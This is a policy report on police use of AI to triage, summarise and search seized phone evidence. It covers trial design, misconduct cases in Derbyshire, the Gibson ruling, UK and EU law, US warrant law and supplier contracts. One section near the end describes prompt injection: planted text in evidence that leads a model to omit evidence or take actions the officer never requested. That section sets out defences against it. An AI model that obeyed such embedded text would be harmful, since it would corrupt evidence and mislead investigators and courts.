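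|---|---|---|
| Against the suspect (300) | 180 (60%) | 240 (80%) |
| In the suspect's favour (100) | 60 (60%) | 45 (45%) |
| All (400) | 240 (60%) | 285 (71%) |

Detectives found 19% more key evidence with the tool, but a quarter less of the evidence that might clear someone. Reporting only the increase would be accurate but would hide this drop. A force should want to know why they found less of it before using the tool on a real suspect.

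Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that independent organisations design such tests while police supply the sensitive data. They also recommend involving prosecutors, other lawyers and affected communities. Some workshop participants feared that officers might sabotage an evaluation to protect their jobs, while officials who have promised savings have an incentive to make the tool look good. Hiding from the assessors which pairs used the tool protects against both kinds of bias.

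Forty cases would be enough to detect a large effect but not a rare, disastrous error. The trial also couldn't show whether a lead would have produced a willing witness. Testing that would require a live trial in which forces randomly assigned suitable new cases to the tool or to normal practice and followed them to the end.

### PoliceAI's pilots and the 2027 deadline

The previous government's June 2026 plan gave PoliceAI £75 million over three years and scheduled pilots in up to ten forces in 2026–27 and national use in 2027. PoliceAI does not appear to have published any pilot results by early December 2026.

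The government promised independent tests of accuracy and bias, modelled on its tests of live face recognition. Such tests are a useful start, but face recognition has a fairly clear right answer, because two images either show the same person or they don't. Detectives can reasonably disagree about which of 20,000 messages matter, so a triage tool also needs to be compared with human reviewers.

Police can spare the time for the closed-case trial. At 20 messages a minute, two reviewers would need about 1,330 hours to read all 40 phones, and the detectives' searches would take another 640. The total is roughly one officer's working year, plus the work of preparing the material and scoring the results. The government expected PoliceAI to free the equivalent of 3,000 officers, so this would be a small amount of time to spend finding out whether the triage tools work.

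There isn't enough time to follow live cases to their outcome. In the cash machine investigation, police made the first arrests in December 2024 and a court sentenced the last two men in March 2026, 15 months later, even though everyone pleaded guilty. At that pace, a pilot case with an arrest in September 2026 would finish in December 2027, after the tools were due to reach all forces. The pilots can measure time, leads and errors before then, but they can give the government very little evidence about convictions or wrongful charges.

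The government argues for speed because delay also harms people. Phones sit unexamined while suspects remain free, and criminals already use AI for fraud and fake intimate images. The announcement quotes Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute, who complained that "some of the loudest voices" dwell on the risks without giving equal attention to the benefits. Blair Gibbs of the Police Foundation called for fast decisions. Another argument against long trials is that suppliers may have replaced the model before the results come out.

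Critics answer that speed can make harm more widespread. Kimpel worries that investigators will ask these tools for incriminating material and overlook anything that helps the suspect. Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled* reports that Baroness Newlove, then Victims' Commissioner, feared that Nectar could set back the treatment of rape victims. Nectar, a Palantir system being trialled in Bedfordshire, combines dozens of police databases, including health records and details of people's sex lives. Police have already had to pause some uses of generative AI because of doubts about accuracy, which suggests that they were adopting it faster than they were testing it.

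The critics are right about national use, but their argument is weaker against small pilots, which police would use to get the missing evidence. A mistake in one force's tool affects only that force's cases, but in a national tool it could affect cases in all 43 forces. Frequent model updates are a reason to keep a test ready to rerun.

On 25 November 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether police technology is delivering its intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee could ask PoliceAI to publish results from closed cases for each task before extending that task to all forces. Transcription might pass in time for 2027 while triage needs another year, in which case there would be no good reason to delay transcription or approve triage early.

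## Who may use which tools, on what data and for what purpose

A tool can pass every test on closed cases and still cause harm if an officer uses it for the wrong task or gives it the wrong material, so forces also need rules on permitted use. Two separate investigations in Derbyshire concern possible misuse where effective rules may have been lacking. Both rest on allegations, and neither had led to a finding against anyone at the time of the latest reports.

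### Two investigations in Derbyshire

A detective is under criminal investigation on suspicion of offences including perverting the course of justice. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, unnamed sources allege that he used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. The Crown Prosecution Service has not disclosed how many rape convictions are under review.

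*Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (Police Professional, 2026) reported that Derbyshire Constabulary confirmed the investigation in June 2026. Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, said at the time that he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. On 25 August, Thorne reported that the force had suspended the detective, that the investigation was continuing and that there were no charges.

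The other is a misconduct investigation by the IOPC, the police watchdog, into a senior Derbyshire detective's use of Microsoft Copilot. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the force reviewed the officer's AI use and referred the case to the IOPC on 23 June. The officer allegedly used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The IOPC is also examining whether the officer entered sensitive operational and personal information into it.

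The IOPC investigation began in August and covers the period from May 2025 to June 2026. By 23 October the officer had received a gross misconduct notice, which sets out the allegations and how serious they could be. The notice is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Derbyshire approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. Under this rule an officer could summarise a training manual but hardly any real case, because a useful summary of a burglary file, for example, needs the names of the suspect and witnesses. A force that bars most of the material officers want to put into an approved tool should expect some of them to be tempted to break the rule, though that doesn't excuse a breach.

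### An approved task with an improper purpose

The Court of Appeal ruled on an AI-written statement in *R v Gibson* on 22 September 2026 (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). A police officer had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline in the prompt, asked for a statement that met its "higher harm" category and gave the goal as "the highest sentence".

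The court called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement like this. But it did not reduce the 44-month sentence on this ground. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts that the victim had given in her interview, including that the offender wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her.

Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, and that Copilot was only the means. Officers have always been allowed to write a witness's statement, provided it reflects what the witness said and the witness adopts it as true. On this reading, the ruling doesn't ban tools that draft statements from interviews. But it shows that a list of approved tools and tasks is not enough, since an officer could carry out an approved task, such as drafting a statement from a transcript,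 for the improper purpose of securing the longest possible sentence.

The same purpose is harder to notice in a search. If a detective asks for "the messages most likely to get Liam Shaw charged", every message in the results may be genuine. The court's words about witness statements don't cover that query, so a force's own rules need to cover it.

### What the 2026 pause covers

Police Professional reports that in June 2026 Murray told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements and other material because of doubts about its reliability. Irish Legal News describes this as a request to "some forces" to pause using AI in court documents until safeguards were ready. Thorne describes a broader instruction for police in England and Wales to pause some generative uses in criminal justice work, including court statements.

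These accounts agree that the pause covers court statements, but differ on which forces must stop and what else is included. A case summary for prosecutors probably counts as a court document, especially since a court may rely on it at sentencing. A ranked list of messages that only a detective reads probably doesn't count, nor does a summary that helps a detective take over a case. The pause therefore applies to documents that prosecutors and courts can examine, but seems to leave out most of the earlier triage.

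By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the pause had ended. It is also unclear how binding the pause was. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* makes each chief officer responsible for deciding when and how their force uses AI, and PoliceAI does not take operational decisions or judge whether using a tool is ethical. Murray's instruction probably depended on chief officers agreeing to follow it.

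PoliceAI is also responsible for speeding up adoption. Its first-year priorities include case file assistants, disclosure assistants and rapid analysis of footage, along with safeguards for Copilot. This is consistent with the pause if forces stop using general chatbots for court documents while PoliceAI tests more suitable tools. But publishing the pause's exact terms would help, because an officer in a force that received no instruction may not know whether it applies.

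### Turning permission into working rules

A rule such as "use AI responsibly" gives a detective with a phone download very little help. In the burglary case, a force could set more specific controls:

| Control | Example for the phone ending 412 |
|---|---|
| Approved tool | Only the force's own search tool, in the version it has tested |
| Permitted task | Find and rank messages; no judgement about who is guilty or truthful |
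| Barred data | No messages with lawyers, and nothing outside the search authority |
| Access by role | Only officers assigned to the burglary, with a separate role for auditors |
| Named responsibility | The lead detective for each decision, a senior officer for the tool |
| Sanction | Retraining for a careless mistake, misconduct proceedings for deliberate misuse |

Software can enforce some of these controls, such as blocking officers outside a case from opening its phone data and removing messages with lawyers before the model processes anything. A supervisor has to review how the output influenced decisions, because software can't easily detect whether a detective treats a ranking as a suggestion or as proof of guilt.

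Restricting access by role matters more when a tool combines many databases. An officer may have good reason to see a witness's phone number but none to see her medical records, and a summary can reveal both. The software should therefore check permissions before it retrieves records. If the model processes the medical records and the tool only hides the citation, the summary could still include a diagnosis.

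National guidance is broader. A 2023 covenant by the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) commits forces to use AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The NPCC has since published an AI strategy and an adoption playbook, and the College of Policing has professional guidance on data-driven technologies. Officers should have regard to the College's guidance but may depart from it with good reason. All of this can apply to tools that only rank or summarise, but general principles are too broad to determine how many unread messages a force should sample before it drops a suspect.

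Sanctions work only if a force can detect misuse. Dorset Police found no disciplinary proceedings for AI misuse between January 2023 and the end of May 2026. That could mean its staff followed the rules, or that misuse went undetected.

Some forces would struggle to find out how their officers use AI on evidence. A researcher asked the Police Service of Northern Ireland how it recorded, reviewed and disclosed AI analysis of evidence. In PSNI's *AI-assisted evidence analysis* (2026), the force refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. It said it would have to search all its case records by hand, which would take far longer than the 18 hours the law allows for such requests. A force that has to search every case file to answer this question can't check very well whether officers follow its rules, though the refusal doesn't show that they misuse AI.

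American agencies have a similar problem with unapproved tools, such as a free chatbot on an officer's own phone. *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?* (Handlogten, 2026) found no state or federal rule written for this use in policing. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware. Its general security requirements still matter, but a local agency that wants a specific rule on chatbots has to write its own.

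The Washington State Patrol bars AI on its devices unless it has authorised the application, but this rule may not cover an officer's own phone. Illinois State Police bars staff from putting criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system, whichever device they use. The Illinois rule doesn't cover private tools that the agency has bought, so a force would be wise to combine the two approaches.

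### UK data protection law

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how police in the UK use personal data to investigate crime. It covers triage tools because it applies whether software ranks, summarises or only stores the data. Police need a specific purpose and may not use excessive data for it. Processing sensitive data, such as details of someone's health, ethnicity or sex life, normally has to be strictly necessary. Most phones contain some sensitive data, even in a burglary case.

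The Act also requires police, as far as possible, to separate facts from personal assessments, and to distinguish between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses. An LLM summary that replaces "L" with "Liam Shaw" arguably presents an assessment as a fact. If a linking tool merges a witness called Daniel Reed with his convicted father, it removes the required distinction between witnesses and convicted people.

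Reusing the data for another inquiry needs its own justification. Police may use information from the burglary phone to investigate drug dealing if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. They shouldn't add the phone to a permanent searchable collection just because it might be useful one day. When a victim or witness hands over a phone voluntarily, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 also requires police to reasonably believe that it holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, however quickly a tool could search it.

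The rules on automated decisions are much narrower. Until February 2026, police could not normally take a significant decision about someone by purely automated means unless the law required or authorised it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they may now take more of these decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including a way for the person to contest the decision and have a human review it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Police can withhold some safeguards to protect an investigation if a human reconsiders the decision.

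A ranking tool will usually fall outside these rules, which apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human input. The law defines a significant decision as one with an adverse legal effect, or a similarly serious effect, on a person. Placing "L never turned up" 46th in a list may harm Liam, but that is not a formal decision about him. A detective then decides whether to arrest him, so a human is involved even if the detective never saw the message.

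The answer could change if the human role became a formality. If a force let software close burglary inquiries whenever it found no leads, and a supervisor approved each batch with one click, a victim could argue that the decision was automated and seriously affected her. A court might disagree about how serious the effect was, but the supervisor's click would be poor evidence of meaningful human involvement.

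### The EU AI Act and tools that "only" search

The EU's AI Act applies to police in EU countries and to suppliers that sell to them, but it doesn't bind British police. One of its high-risk categories covers AI that law enforcement uses to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and test accuracy. Police bodies that use these systems must assign people with the necessary skills and authority to oversee them.

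The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Systems that public authorities already use can have longer to comply. The delay gives regulators time to finish technical standards, but it also lets police buy and deploy these tools before the duties apply.

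Whether a tool falls in the category depends on what its supplier intends it to do:

| Intended function | Is it likely to be high-risk as an evaluation of evidence? |
|---|---|
| Scores how credible a witness is | Yes |
| Labels two statements as contradictory | Arguably, if police use the label to judge reliability |
| Ranks messages by relevance to a burglary | Probably not |
| Summarises statements without assessing them | Probably not |
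| Transcribes or translates a recording | Probably not |

A tool in a listed category can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a later assessment. The Act's introductory text lists indexing, searching, text and speech processing, linking data and translating initial documents as examples of preparatory work. These examples cover nearly all the steps before a detective reads a summary. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document why it applies.

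The exemption is based on the assumption that preparatory output has little influence on the later assessment. This is often wrong for evidence triage, because the detective will assess the case without seeing any message the search left out. The supplier's documents should therefore explain what happens to evidence the tool ranks too low, as well as who makes the final decision.

Despite the exemption, a tool in a listed category is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, movements or reliability. The Act also lists profiling during criminal investigations as a separate category. A tool that sorts Liam's messages by topic may not count as profiling, but one that uses them to rank Liam, Craig and their friends by likely involvement probably does, even if the supplier calls the result a search.

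### Search warrants in the United States

American police generally need a warrant to search a phone they have seized, as the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014). The Fourth Amendment requires the warrant to describe what police may search and seize. Investigators often copy the whole phone and then look for the material the warrant covers. Having a copy of 41,200 messages doesn't permit a detective to search all of them for evidence of any crime.

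The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Hughes* (2020) is a useful guide to AI searches. Police had a warrant to search a man's phone data for evidence of drug dealing, but later searched the same data for names and other terms connected to an armed robbery. The court held that the second search was unlawful because a search must be reasonably directed at evidence of the crime named in the warrant.

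The same reasoning would apply to a prompt. If a warrant covers burglary, "find any criminal activity on this phone" exceeds its scope, even if the detective reads only the top 20 results. Vague queries are a particular problem with LLMs, which can recognise drug deals, immigration problems and affairs that no burglary keyword would find. Police may sometimes use evidence of another crime that they come across during a lawful search, but it is difficult to call the discovery accidental if they wrote a prompt to find it.

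It is harder to say whether scoring a message counts as searching it if no person reads it. A court might treat the scoring as a technical step, since ordinary forensic programs also process whole phones. But an LLM that reads a message and labels it "relevant" does something much closer to what an officer does. Until courts settle this, it would be safer to apply the warrant's limits on dates, accounts and types of data before the model receives anything. This matters most when several phones are collected, since each may have a different warrant.

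State law can be stricter. California requires warrants for electronic information to specify, where appropriate, the time period, the people or accounts, the applications and the types of information. Police must also seal unrelated information and generally need a further court order to use it. In *State v. Mansor* (2018), the Oregon Supreme Court held that prosecutors normally can't use computer evidence from outside the warrant's scope, even if officers found it during a reasonable search. These limits concern the material, so they apply even when a tool only ranks or summarises it.

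Rules about buying and reporting AI are less consistent. California's law on AI-written police reports doesn't cover search tools, while Utah's requires agencies to state which generative tools staff may use. Oakland, California, requires city council approval for police surveillance technology, and its broad definition could include software that analyses data about individuals. In New Jersey, officers in some towns already draft incident reports with AI while others wait for regulation (*As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, News From The States, 2026).

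### Questions for the supplier

A force's rules can fail if its supplier follows different ones. Before any evidence leaves the force's systems, the contract should identify every company that will receive it, including the cloud host and the developer of the AI model. A promise to store data in the UK is not enough if support staff abroad can open the data. The force also needs to know whether prompts and outputs go to the same place as the evidence, because a prompt such as "did Liam attack Sarah?" can be sensitive on its own.

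UK law requires a supplier that processes data for the police to work under a written contract and only on the force's instructions. Training a general model on victims' messages for the supplier's own benefit would go beyond those instructions. The contract should explicitly ban this and cover less obvious uses, such as employees reading conversations to improve the product. Deleting a file may not remove what a trained model has learned from it, so the force has to agree these terms before it uploads anything.

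California's SB 524 limits what suppliers may do with information that police give them for AI-written reports, but it lets them access the data for purposes that include improving accuracy and refining the system. A supplier could argue that these purposes cover some training, so an agency that wants to ban all training on its data should do so in the contract.

The supplier should notify the force before updating the model, give it time to repeat its tests, and let it postpone the update during a serious investigation. If the supplier closes or another company buys it, the force will still need its logs, drafts and links to the evidence, possibly for an appeal many years later. The force should be able to export these records in a format that other software can read, and to test the export while the supplier is still in business.

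Different bodies are responsible for these checks in England and Wales. PoliceAI's laboratory is to test accuracy and performance, while the Police Digital Service assesses cyber security. Individual forces or other national services host the models, and chief officers decide whether to use them. Because a good accuracy result doesn't show that a product is secure, the chief officer needs both assessments in writing for the version the force will run.

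### When the evidence contains instructions

An LLM receives the developer's instructions and the seized material in the same prompt, so it can mistake text in the material for an instruction. Someone might have planted that text deliberately, or it might be an ordinary message. Either way, the model could leave evidence out of a summary or take an action the officer never requested.

Developers can reduce this risk by marking the evidence clearly and testing how the model reacts to misleading text, but they can't yet eliminate it. A force should therefore choose tools with limited powers, so that a misdirected model can't do much damage. A tool that summarises phone 412 needs to read a copy of that phone's data, but it doesn't need to delete files, send emails, browse the web, open other cases or change a police record.

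Limiting a tool's powers doesn't prevent misleading summaries, because the tool must still be able to write summaries. The officer still has to check important claims against the original files. If a file contains suspicious instructions, the tool should show them to a person instead of silently removing the file, since an attempt to hide evidence may itself be a lead.

### What police leaders, campaigners and the regulator want

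Few police leaders argue that forces should avoid AI altogether. In September 2026, Derbyshire's policing boss called AI a "global threat" but argued that the force was too short of money to cope with demand without it (Bisknell, 2026, *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*). Demand is a good reason to automate some work, but a weaker reason to use a general chatbot for decisions about risk, because a force with too few officers can still choose which tasks to automate first.

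Civil liberties groups object to decisions that the public can't see. Liberty's *Predictive policing* describes a database that Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police created to give people risk scores. The database held data on more than 90% of the city's population, including mental health records and teenage pregnancies. The authorities dropped two of the scoring models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate or unfit for operational use. These were predictive models, so their failure is weak evidence of how well an LLM summarises the contents of a phone. But the complaint about secrecy applies to both, since residents can't challenge a use of their data that they don't know about.

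The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, doesn't oppose police AI in principle, but in its guidance it expects human reviewers to have the authority and competence to change an outcome. It doesn't consider routine approval of the AI's output sufficient. Police must assess the privacy risks before they start high-risk processing, and consult the regulator if they can't reduce a high risk. This leaves most of the work to the force, and the regulator is unlikely to examine a tool it hasn't heard about.

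The Home Office has promised a public registry listing each AI tool the police use, its purpose, its risks and how the force reduces them. The government said in June 2026 that it expected every chief constable to complete it, although police leaders were still agreeing what to disclose and some details would probably remain exempt. An entry for the search tool would give Liam's lawyer a reason to ask whether police had used it on his friend's phone. The registry couldn't show a detective's private use of a chatbot, because no force would have approved it or known to list it.
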